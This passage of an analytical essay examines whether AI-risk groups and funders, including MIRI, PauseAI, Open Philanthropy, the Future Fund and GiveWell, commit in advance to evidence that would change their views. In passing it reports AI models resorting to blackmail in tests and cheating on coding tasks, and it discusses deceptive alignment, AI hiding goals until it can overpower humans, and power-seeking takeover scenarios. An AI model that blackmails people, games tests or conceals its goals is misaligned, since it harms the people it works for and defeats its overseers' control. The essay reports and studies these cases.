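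Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger disagreed. They said they had always expected an advanced AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. Bensinger pointed to a MIRI paper on value learning, which had said that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them, just as people use contraception although they know that evolution "designed" sex for reproduction. Bensinger also asked what GPT-4 added, since an AI could always have asked a human which outcomes were good.

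Barnett had said explicitly that he was not accusing MIRI of expecting AI to misunderstand human values, but much of the early discussion was about that accusation. A year later, he admitted that careless wording had made the misreading predictable, and he restated his point. He wrote that around 2015, many people in AI safety had expected a general AI to pursue the exact goal it was given to a disastrous extreme. He said the worry did not fit language models in that respect, because they generally do what the user intended.

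Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early, and that this changed some of their models of AI. He also said that MIRI had thought of specifying the right values as a smallish but nontrivial part of alignment. If so, progress on that part should have changed MIRI's estimate slightly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that MIRI had given researchers an 80% chance of specifying human values well enough, and a 10% chance of then making a powerful AI care about them. The chance of success at both would be 8%, leaving a 92% chance of failure. If GPT-4 had completely solved the first problem, the chance of failure would fall to 90%.

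MIRI's refusal to become much more optimistic was therefore consistent with the view it says it held. But nobody can check whether it held that view with those weights, because it never wrote down what a model like GPT-4 would imply. The two sides ended up arguing about the meaning of essays dating back to 2007. One reader thought that many people in the community, not only MIRI's staff, had changed their minds between 2007 and 2023 without noticing. MIRI could have prevented most of the argument by stating in 2015 how much a well-behaved language model would lower its estimate.

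In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Soares, Lawfare described Yudkowsky's pessimism as stable since 2022, though much had changed in AI.

### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky did make one public prediction that a rival, Paul Christiano, opposed with numbers. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who expected AI to transform the world more gradually than Yudkowsky did. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) set out the terms. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem.

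Yudkowsky and Christiano staked their credibility on whether an AI would win a gold medal. If a medal was 16% likely on Yudkowsky's view and 8% likely on Christiano's, someone who had trusted the two views equally should favour Yudkowsky's by two to one after a win. If no AI won gold, the same person should favour Christiano's, but only by 92 to 84, or about 52% to 48%.

Christiano said in advance how a gold medal would change his estimates. The probability he gave to transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to about 40%, and the probability he gave to a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt leap in what AI can do, from 30% to 50%. A silver or bronze medal would change neither. His statement meets all four requirements because it names an event that anyone could check and that could happen well before any catastrophe, sets a deadline, and gives the consequences in figures.

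In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental models had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. A commenter on the post setting out the bet's terms reported that a prediction market on the question had resolved to "yes", with Christiano's confirmation. Yudkowsky had won the bet, though neither model solved the hardest problem.

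Winning the bet showed less about AI than the odds suggest. Epoch AI argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. Christiano had also warned that the bet was mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. The bet had little bearing on his deeper disagreements with Yudkowsky, such as whether progress in economically important areas would be continuous.

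A worse flaw of the bet, as a safeguard for MIRI, was that it could raise confidence in Yudkowsky's view a good deal but could hardly lower it, because he had also thought a gold medal unlikely. Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too could take a real risk, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time. Yudkowsky suggested some events that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but in most cases Yudkowsky could win only if the world was about to end, so he would collect his winnings just before it did.

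Christiano seems to have moved in the direction he predicted. In the comments under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), someone who had just spoken to him reported that he now gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, which he defines as the economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one. This report is second-hand, and much besides the olympiad had happened by then. The same discussion shows that without dated statements, people can later disagree about what was predicted. One participant recalled explaining, around 2018, why a fast takeoff seemed implausible, especially the idea that an AI would improve itself within days or months, before anyone had seen anything comparable, which seemed completely implausible. According to this participant, people now said they had never predicted this and that their model only did not rule it out. Another replied that a 2008 paper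 by Yudkowsky had been openly undecided about the speed.

### PauseAI's conditions for ending a pause

PauseAI, a campaign group that the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants governments to agree on a worldwide pause in training the most powerful general AI systems. Under its published proposal, training could resume once developers could guarantee safety, which PauseAI takes to require a strong scientific consensus, and proof, that researchers have solved the alignment problem. Developers could release the resulting models only if independent testers found no dangerous capabilities in them.

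Outsiders could check some of PauseAI's conditions. A survey could show whether, for example, nine in ten alignment researchers think the problem is solved, but PauseAI would first have to say which researchers count and how many must agree. The demand for proof is harder to assess, because researchers have not agreed on a mathematical statement of the alignment problem. Independent testers can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that it has none. PauseAI defines the systems it wants paused much more precisely than it defines these conditions, using measures such as the computing power used to train them.

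PauseAI's pause has no end date either, and PauseAI accepts that it would be permanent if alignment turns out to be unsolvable. The halt MIRI wants would similarly last until human understanding had "drastically changed" and nobody malicious or careless could get hold of the systems. MIRI admitted that regulators might find it difficult to tell when it was safe to go on. Soares suggested working on human enhancement instead, partly because success there would be easier to recognize.

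A campaign has reasons to keep such a condition vague. Companies could train their systems to pass a precise test without making them safe, and nobody yet knows what a solution will look like. But PauseAI could keep the condition and still commit to a review date, for instance by asking a named panel every two years whether the evidence for a pause had grown stronger or weaker. It would also need to ask the panel whether the danger had been small all along. Its conditions do not cover that possibility, which a group founded on the belief that the risk is high would find hardest to admit. If researchers solve alignment, by contrast, PauseAI can say that the danger was real and is now over.

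### What would count against "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published their essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that many steps lie between a gain in capability and deployment. Companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn to work with them, and organizations and laws have to adapt, all of which takes time. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious. So even if AI's abilities grew very fast, the effects would come gradually, and society would have many opportunities to shape them.

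In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor observed that this makes the thesis "almost tautological" to many readers. They were happy to call it a very weak claim, but thought it still worth stating because people who expect superintelligence soon reject it, and contradictory worldviews can each seem obvious to the people who hold them. They did not claim the thesis was certain, and thought that if it was wrong, it was more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

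Much of the guide is about what should not change a reader's mind. Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, disappointed many people. They told new sympathizers that they might have misunderstood the thesis, which did not depend on AI's abilities levelling off. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough the next day should not make anyone more sceptical of it. To their credit, they turned down support they thought unearned. But their position also means that news about what AI can do, which is most of the news about AI, hardly bears on their thesis.

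In "AI as Normal Technology", the closest thing to a condition for changing the view is a footnote on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones. The footnote says that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The main text, however, says that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the system and better technical design can't remove them. The two statements are compatible if the claim about those obstacles is tentative, but the paper does not say how much confidence in the thesis would fall, or how much self-improvement it would take.

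The original essay, "AI as Normal Technology", makes more testable predictions. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A forecasting tournament could test the first prediction fairly easily. But the essay gives no deadline and does not say that a win for AI would count against its thesis, which is mainly about how fast AI spreads.

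The speed at which AI spreads is a more direct test, but the two sides read the same figures differently. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. But Narayanan and Kapoor also reported that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose them automatically. They took this as a sign that companies were doing the hard work of improving products, as they had expected. It could also be weak evidence against their view, since one product change quickly removed a barrier that had lasted almost a year.

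Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that each side seemed to grow more certain as more evidence came out. That is a symptom of lock-in on at least one side, and agreeing in advance on a figure that would change their minds would help. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a warning system that shows when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They said that crossing such a threshold would put their claims about other barriers to a harder test. They could go further and say, for example, that they would give up the claim that barriers to adoption are slow to fall if agents crossed the threshold for legal work and took over half of the work at large law firms within two years.

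On a smaller point, Narayanan and Kapoor first dismissed the common feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but later decided they were wrong. Companies now release new abilities to everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that this had probably made AI spread slightly faster. The change moved them slightly away from their premise, and they credited it to their own experience, not to any condition they had set.

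The guide also announced a joint statement with the AI 2027 team, whose scenario has AI becoming superhuman within a few years. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, organized the statement, and the magazine *Asterisk* published it in November 2025. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it were built and deployed in the near future. This gave Narayanan and Kapoor a clearer condition than any in the guide, since AI would fall outside their framework if strong AGI arrived within a few years. But they had argued elsewhere that people might not know, even afterwards, whether someone had built AGI, so the two sides could still disagree about whether it had arrived.

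Narayanan and Kapoor now have more to lose by changing their minds than when they published "AI as Normal Technology". They called the essay the most influential thing either of them had done, renamed their newsletter after it and began turning it into a book planned for 2027. The table shows grades for the main statements from both sides.

| Statement | Observable event | Date | Named consequence | Real chance before the harm |
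|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI: someone solves alignment in time | No agreed test | None | Less support for government intervention, according to one staff member | Very small, in MIRI's view |
| Christiano: an AI wins olympiad gold | Yes | End of 2025 | Yes, in figures | Yes |
| PauseAI: consensus and proof that alignment is solved | Partly | None | Training resumes | Unknown |
| AI as Normal Technology: AI achieves recursive self-improvement | Partly | None | The thesis is "more likely" wrong | Yes |
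| AI as Normal Technology: AI outperforms trained forecasters | Yes | None | None | Yes |
| Joint statement: strong AGI arrives soon | Partly | "Near future" | AI is no longer normal | Possibly, but with little warning |

The only complete statement came from Christiano, who was speaking for himself and had no organization founded on the answer.

### Theses that predict no warning signs

MIRI could defend its low marks by appealing to its view that an AI too weak to overpower humans will mostly behave well whether or not it shares their values. On this view, developers train the AI to behave well, and a clever AI with other goals would have reason to hide them. A difference in values would show only once the AI was strong enough to overpower humans. If that is true, there may be no event before the disaster that should reassure MIRI, and it could not name one without misstating its view.

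In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that a theory like this can't be tested. They compare it to suspecting that a colleague's homemade cookies are part of a plot to poison everyone at the office. The suspicion would survive any number of harmless cookies, but it is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. The three have a stake in this too, because they run Mechanize and were answering people who say its work will destroy the world, but that doesn't affect whether their argument is right.

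Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, disagreed with Barnett, arguing that a theory is testable only in comparison with another theory. If both the pessimists and their critics expect capable, mostly friendly AI until very late, events before then can't show which theory is right, and the critics' theory is just as untestable. Others in the discussion added that people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps towards it, as when they expect a strong chess program to beat a human but can't say which moves it will make. Barnett answered that forecasters need a good reason to think the end is easier to predict than the middle. Chess provides one because it has fixed rules and a single opponent, but he saw no comparable reason for AI.

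Kokotajlo's point about logic seems right. Before telescopes, someone could have guessed correctly that the stars were distant suns with planets of their own, and the lack of visible planets would not have counted against the guess. But if nothing that happens beforehand can lower the estimate, the rules of probability imply that nothing beforehand can raise it either.

MIRI has not kept to that. GPT-4's abilities made some of its staff more pessimistic. In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI misbehaving, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and another Claude model regularly cheating on coding tasks. They say this is just what they would expect if AI had "alien drives". They also say that friendly behaviour is poor evidence of friendliness, because developers train models to show it. Barnett and colleagues reply that everything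 on the list is typically human behaviour, so the list fits a theory of "human drives" better and supports the opposite conclusion.

If training makes good behaviour likely in any case, it is reasonable to learn more from bad behaviour than from good, but not to learn only from the bad. Suppose a group thinks there is an 80% chance that AI has alien drives. It also thinks misbehaviour of this sort by 2025 would be 90% likely with alien drives and 60% likely without them. The misbehaviour should then raise its estimate from 80% to about 86%, and an absence of misbehaviour should have lowered it to 50%. Anyone who treats the list as evidence for alien drives must accept that some such fall would have been warranted if the misbehaviour hadn't occurred. If Barnett and his colleagues are right that the behaviour fits human drives better, it was more likely without alien drives than with them,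 and the list should lower the estimate.

MIRI could therefore have written a useful statement in 2022, promising to lower its estimate by a given amount if leading models went three years without such behaviour. The behaviour did appear in that time, so MIRI would not have had to lower its estimate. It could still write a statement about later models, based on how often outside testers catch them deceiving people or evading controls. An organization whose thesis really does predict no warning signs can't use this safeguard or cite events in its favour. It would have to rely on arguments, and in 2022 and 2023 two funders offered large prizes for arguments that could change their minds.

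## Prizes for changing a funder's mind: the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and GiveWell

In September 2022, the Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered money to anyone who could show that its beliefs about AI were wrong. GiveWell made a similar offer that month for challenges to its estimates of how much good charities do. Open Philanthropy ran a contest much like the Future Fund's in 2023.

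A prize is a way of commissioning criticism in which the critics volunteer, so the funder does not have to guess who has the best objection and can hear from people it has never met.

### The Future Fund's offer

In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead and colleagues (2022) wrote that the fund's interest in AI depended on difficult judgments that outsiders had not examined enough. They thought it "really possible" that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", that the fund should focus on AI even more, or that it was working on the wrong parts of the problem. Any of these would change where the fund sent hundreds of millions of dollars.

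The Future Fund published three probabilities. It offered $500,000 for an analysis that persuaded it to change one of them to a set figure, and $1.5 million for a larger change to either of the first two. In the table, the ratio after each target shows how strong the evidence must be to reach it.

| Claim | Starting estimate | $500,000, down | $500,000, up | $1.5 million, down | $1.5 million, up |
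|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% (2.3 to 1) | 35% (3.1 to 1) | 3% (5.7 to 1) | 75% (17 to 1) |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% (2.3 to 1) | 45% (3.3 to 1) | 3% (8.1 to 1) | 75% (12 to 1) |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% (3.5 to 1) | No prize | No prize | No prize |

The ratios come from Bayes' rule, which is simplest when probabilities are written as odds. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times as likely the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. A probability of 15% is odds of 15 to 85, or about 0.176, and 75% is odds of 3 to 1. Moving from 15% to 75% therefore takes evidence that is 17 times as likely if the claim is true (3 divided by 0.176). Moving from 15% down to 3%, which is odds of 3 to 97, takes evidence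 that is 5.7 times as likely if the claim is false.

The fund therefore offered the same $1.5 million for evidence of very different strengths. Winning it by arguing that the danger was smaller took evidence a third as strong as winning it by arguing that the danger was greater. A judge might keep reading until the estimate reached either 3% or 75%. If the judge updated coherently, the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, would have to average 15%, so the estimate would reach 3% five times out of six. This was a sensible bias for a fund whose grants assumed that the danger was serious, since it made the prize easier to win for the less welcome conclusion.

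Still, 5.7 to 1 is a high bar for an essay. A clever writer can argue for low risk whether or not the risk is low, so a persuasive essay is weak evidence unless it contains facts or reasoning that the judge had not already taken into account. Two completely independent arguments, each just good enough for the $500,000 prize, would together have brought the estimate to 3.1%, just short of the threshold for the larger prize.

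The 15% was also one person's estimate. Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, explained in a footnote that the probabilities were his own and not necessarily those of his colleagues or the fund's donors. To win, an entrant had to change Beckstead's mind, and nobody else could check whether that had happened. The fund's decisions were final, and it would not explain why it had ignored a particular entry. It did not say which grants it would stop making if an estimate fell to 3%.

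The fund acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. So it asked Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to choose a panel of superforecasters, generalist forecasters with unusually accurate records on short-term questions. The panel would independently read some of the most popular entries. If it thought the fund had wrongly refused one of the large prizes, the entrant would get at least $200,000. The panel could not make the fund change its estimate or its grants, but a payment against the fund's verdict would have publicly embarrassed the fund.

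The Future Fund also offered $200,000 for a critique that became the standard one, even if it didn't move any estimate far enough to win another prize. The fund named Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute as past work that might have qualified, although Karnofsky had since given up much of it.

Entries were due by 23 December, but in November FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's whole team resigned. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, said the prizes would very probably never be paid and encouraged entrants to save their work for Open Philanthropy's contest. The collapse had nothing to do with AI and left no evidence on whether $1.5 million could have changed the fund's mind.

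### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy opened its contest in March 2023 with two questions close to the Future Fund's: how likely AGI was by 2043, and how likely humanity was, if AGI arrived by 2070, to suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of it. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Prizes would go to the essays that did most to inform the judges, rather than to those that moved a probability by a set amount. An essay could inform a judge by changing their estimate, clarifying a concept or identifying a crux.

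Before the contest, the Open Philanthropy judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe. Moving someone from 5% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 to 1, which is stronger than the Future Fund had required for its largest prize. The judges could already read the same reports and talk to each other whenever they liked, and they still disagreed, so it would have been surprising if a stranger's essay had brought them to agreement.

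Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists six winners, who shared $225,000. All six argued for less worry about AI, or at least about one way it could go wrong.

Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won $50,000 for an argument from interest rates. They argued that people have little reason to save if they expect to be either far richer or dead within a few years, so lenders would demand higher interest if investors thought transformative AI was near, whether they expected it to turn out well or badly. Long-term rates were too low to reflect such a belief, so they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within thirty years. Readers could accept this argument and still think that investors were wrong. One critic, who had published a rebuttal before the prizes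 were awarded, conceded only that interest rates did not reflect the possibility of transformative AI, and was puzzled that the judges had rated the essay so highly.

Quintin Pope also won $50,000, for arguing against the "sharp left turn", an idea of MIRI's Nate Soares. Soares thought an AI's abilities might suddenly become much more general, and that the good behaviour its developers had trained into it would not survive the change. Human history looks like a precedent, because evolution shaped brains slowly for millions of years and then people suddenly built civilizations and pursued aims of their own. Pope argued that culture explains the suddenness. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, but once people could teach their children, knowledge accumulated. AI developers already train each model on an enormous amount of accumulated knowledge, so Pope did not expect a comparable leap.

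David Wheaton and Zach Freitas-Groff each received $37,500. Wheaton put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI hides its real goals during training, below 1% by default. He argued that an AI would need long-term goals and a good understanding of its own situation before it could do this, and that ordinary training would probably first teach it what its developers wanted. Freitas-Groff based starting estimates of the chance of a catastrophe or takeover on how often comparable events had happened.

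The two $25,000 prizes went to Michael Cohen, who argued that an AI trained only to imitate people would probably not threaten humanity's survival, and to Alex Bates, who examined how forecasters combine uncertain numbers. For example, suppose a catastrophe requires two things to go wrong, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, but nobody knows which. The average for each is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives a risk of 25%. But the four possible combinations give risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, so the risk is below 10% in three of the four cases, and the average is high only because of the fourth. The overall chance of disaster is still 25%, so it is unclear whether this should reassure a funder.

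Schukraft warned that the judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays and had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. When a reader asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, he replied that the organization had no single view on such questions. Of the employees who had served as judges, he said, "I wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton." He was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical than Open Philanthropy, because it had been looking for the best challenges to its worldview.

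Some readers asked which arguments had changed which judge's estimate. Another was upset because the list of winners made it look as if Open Philanthropy were losing interest in AI risk just when it was becoming urgent, and asked for a statement of its views at the top of the announcement. A funder that publicly rewards its critics therefore runs a small risk of upsetting its supporters, even if it hasn't changed its mind.

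Schukraft's first answer also makes lock-in harder to detect. Open Philanthropy's AI grants were based on some rough view of the danger, but if it has no official estimate, nobody can show that this view failed to change. It had recorded the range of its judges' estimates before the contest and could have published an updated range afterwards. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, does not seem to have published any grant decision or revised estimate that it credits to the contest.

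Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risks, which it considered the best recent challenge to its AI worldview. It had already recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute, though not for the tournament.

### Outside reviews of Open Philanthropy's own research

Open Philanthropy had also been paying for criticism in a more traditional way. In April 2021 its researcher Joe Carlsmith finished *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a long report on whether AI systems might seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He split the argument into six premises, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%. Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review a draft and give their own estimates.

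That December, Carlsmith published the reviews from everyone who allowed it, along with his replies, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). By then ten people had given public estimates of the risk, seven below Carlsmith's 5% and three above it. The philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002%, partly because he saw little positive argument that AI would seek power. Soares put it above 77%. He expected governments and companies to respond so incompetently that the result would be disastrous even if alignment were not very hard.

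In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to above 10%, without giving a reason. Even a rise from 5% to 10% is not a small revision, since it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of a little over 2 to 1. Most of his reviewers were less worried than he was, so moving towards their views would probably have lowered his estimate. He may have found the pessimists' arguments better, or he may have been reacting to public progress in AI. By September 2022, Ajeya Cotra, who had written Open Philanthropy's main report on when transformative AI might arrive, had also moved to earlier dates. Both revisions went towards the premise behind Open Philanthropy's AI grants, so neither shows that review could have moved Open Philanthropy the other way.

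The second round of reviews was a better test, because the reviewers had not been chosen for their opinions about AI. The Future Fund started the project, and Open Philanthropy took it over after the fund collapsed, with a $231,000 contract for Good Judgment to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report. Twenty-one superforecasters reviewed it, and the table shows their combined figures from May 2023 beside Carlsmith's original ones.

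| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Versions that would not seek power are much harder to build than versions that would, but look attractive anyway | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
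| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They expected the technology to arrive, companies to want it, and safe versions to be hard to build. They were less worried about what would happen next, particularly about whether people would fail to stop a dangerous system after it first did serious harm. Their low total therefore mostly reflected their judgment of people and institutions, rather than a belief that alignment would be easy.

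Carlsmith wrote that he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, towards the superforecasters' views. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on such distant questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He also thought the last premise was largely a question of ethics, on which forecasters have no special authority.

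These are fair reasons, but a locked-in researcher could give all of them too. Carlsmith did apply the rule about expected evidence to himself, which counts in his favour. He wrote that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, their lower numbers had to make him less confident. How much less depended on what he had expected. He thought he would have expected lower numbers, which would make the required change small, but he admitted that he had not written this down in advance. If he had written a sentence such as "if they say 1%, I will go from 10% to 8%" before the results came in, readers could have checked whether he took the review as seriously as he had planned to.

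### GiveWell's contest

GiveWell publishes spreadsheets that estimate how much good each charity's work does compared with giving the same money directly to poor households. In its Change Our Mind Contest, outsiders had to criticize one of these estimates and propose a change that could materially alter the result. GiveWell received 49 entries that met the rules. It gave two first prizes of $20,000, eight honourable mentions of $5,000 and $500 to each of the other 39. It also gave $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute, a research group whose earlier criticism had helped inspire the contest. The total was $119,500, less than a tenth of what the Future Fund had offered for a large change in one number. A GiveWell staff member split the entries into 100 suggestions and kept a list of what GiveWell planned to do about each.

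One first prize went to Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present, who reviewed GiveWell's analysis of chlorinating drinking water. They calculated that a programme called Dispensers for Safe Water was 23% less cost-effective than GiveWell thought. GiveWell accepted some of their points and guessed that its own estimate would change by 5 to 10%.

The other went to Noah Haber, for an essay on the "optimizer's curse". Suppose that two programmes each do ten times as much good as cash, and that GiveWell funds anything it rates at twelve or above. It has excellent data on the first and always rates it at ten. Its data on the second are poor, so it rates that one at either six or fourteen. GiveWell will then fund only the second programme, and only when its rating is too high. Haber suggested that GiveWell calculate a range of possible results for each programme and rank programmes by a pessimistic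 figure, such as the one with a 20% chance of being too high.

A year later, in December 2023, GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* credited the contest with changing its stance on publishing uncertainty. GiveWell promised to give high and low figures for its main inputs, and in some cases for its final estimates. But it rejected Haber's rule for ranking programmes, arguing that it already marked down doubtful evidence and that a second penalty would take it further from what it believed. For example, it counted only 13% of the income gain that researchers had measured after children were treated for parasitic worms. It did not expect the new approach to change its grants much. Later, in answer to an online question, the GiveWell researcher Alex Cohen acknowledged that GiveWell had still not added the ranges to its final estimates and should do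 so. Tanae Rao, who had co-written one of the honourable mentions, continued to argue for the fuller approach in *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*.

The best-documented change came from the critique that preceded the contest. In July 2022, McGuire, Dupret and Plant of the Happier Lives Institute pointed out that GiveWell assumed deworming would raise a child's later income by the same proportion for forty years. In the main study, from Kenya, the measured gain fell by about two-thirds between the ten-year and twenty-year surveys. They first calculated that allowing for this decline would cut the value of deworming by 60 to 70%. After GiveWell objected to their starting figure, they accepted that 10 to 30% was more reasonable.

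*GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* (Cohen, 2023) explains how GiveWell reached its own answer. If the decline was real, deworming was worth about 19% less. But the surveys had measured income in different ways and their margins of error overlapped, so the decline might be noise. Cohen gave each possibility a weight of one half, which made the reduction about 10%. GiveWell (2023) recorded the change in its public log, citing the institute's criticism, and the estimates for its deworming programmes fell by 10 to 12%.

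This is a good example of a critic causing a change, because GiveWell published its old and new estimates, the calculation linking them, and the names of the people who prompted the change. The effect on its grants was modest. The estimate for deworming in Lagos fell from 9.9 to 8.9 times the value of cash, when GiveWell wanted roughly ten, but in most places the change was too small to affect a funding decision. GiveWell had calculated that if it had cut its estimate by 10 to 30% in 2019, it would have recommended $2 million to $8 million less for deworming since then, out of $55 million.

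The prize-winning critique had questioned the right programme, but field measurements did far more to change GiveWell's mind. GiveWell had recommended about $65 million for Dispensers for Safe Water in January 2022. Its *Lookback* later put the grant at only five times the value of cash, because fewer people were using the chlorine than expected. Evidence Action, which ran the programme, reported surveys in which 70% fewer people had detectable chlorine in their water than its own monitoring had indicated. GiveWell gave these results as its reason for not renewing the grant.

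GiveWell's staff also did better than its contest entrants when they examined their own work. In 2023 they looked for faults in the analysis of its four top charities. According to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025, this led it to make about $37 million of grants in 2024 that it would not otherwise have made and to avoid about $20 million that it would have made. Its grants that year came to about $340 million. The estimates of the exercise's effect are GiveWell's rough guesses, and staff who rate their own exercise may be generous. But they could see unpublished data and spend months on a problem, and they knew which grants were coming up. Most of the money moved because staff had started comparing several sources for how many people a disease kills, where before they had often relied on one.

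### Why a number is easier to give up than a worldview

None of this affected GiveWell's founding idea, that careful estimates can identify charities that do an unusual amount of good. One reader of *The winners of the Change Our Mind Contest* (Arjmand, 2022), which reported the results, commented that the most worrying criticisms were more basic: countries might escape poverty through economic growth and not through charity, and health aid might prop up dictators by letting them spend less on health. Another reader replied that GiveWell already adjusts for governments cutting their own spending, so an entrant could have raised that point. The argument about growth was outside the rules because it does not criticize any estimate in the spreadsheets. The contest changed GiveWell's estimates and some of its methods, but its rules left little room for it to change more.

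A critic of a spreadsheet can point to the cell that is wrong. Anyone can then change it and see how the total moves, so people can agree on the effect of a correction even if they disagree about the correction itself. GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute started with very different figures for deworming but were close within months, because they could trace the gap to a few inputs. The consequences were also bearable, since GiveWell could lower its estimate for deworming by a tenth without anyone losing a job, and the money it saved could go to malaria nets.

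Carlsmith's report shows that putting a worldview into numbers is not enough to get the same result. His estimate multiplies six probabilities, so changing one can greatly change the total. If he had replaced his 40% for disempowerment with the superforecasters' 5% and kept everything else, his total would have fallen from 5% to about 0.6%. Both sides could see exactly where they disagreed, but there was no study of disempowerment comparable to the Kenyan one, and neither side had the data to show that the other was wrong.

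A worldview also usually rests on several claims. A judge's 15% estimate might consist of six points for AI that deceives its developers, five for AI that companies release carelessly, and four for everything else. If Wheaton's essay persuaded this judge that deception will never happen, the estimate would fall to about 9%, a large change for one essay but too small to have won even the Future Fund's smaller prize. A judge can keep accepting good objections one at a time in this way and remain nearly as worried as before, which may be reasonable but looks just like lock-in from outside.

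The consequences of conceding also differ. If the Future Fund had moved its estimate to 3%, it would have had to question the purpose of its AI staff, and the researchers it funded would have had to look for other funding. Open Philanthropy was in the same position on a larger scale.

### Who chooses the judges

In all three contests, the funder that entrants were trying to persuade picked the judges. Open Philanthropy and GiveWell used their own staff. The Future Fund made the decision itself, except that superforecasters had limited power to award a consolation prize.

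Funders have a good reason to judge these prizes themselves. A funder wants to know whether an argument persuades the people who make its grants, and an outside panel cannot tell it that. Outside judges could award the prize to an essay that the funder thinks is nonsense, and the funder would then pay the prize and continue as before. But when a funder judges challenges to its own views, people who expect bias may not enter, and a decision not to award the large prize is hard to interpret.

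It would help to separate judging the essays from reconsidering the funder's views, which the contests combined. Outsiders, some nominated by known critics, could judge the essays and award the prizes. The funder's own decision-makers would then have to read the winning essays and publish their estimates from before and after, anonymously if they preferred. To separate the effect of the essays from that of the news, a few colleagues who had not read them could give estimates on the same dates. If the readers' estimates fell from 20% to 14% while their colleagues' stayed at 20%, the essays probably caused the change. This would take a few days of staff time, and Open Philanthropy had already collected the first set of estimates.

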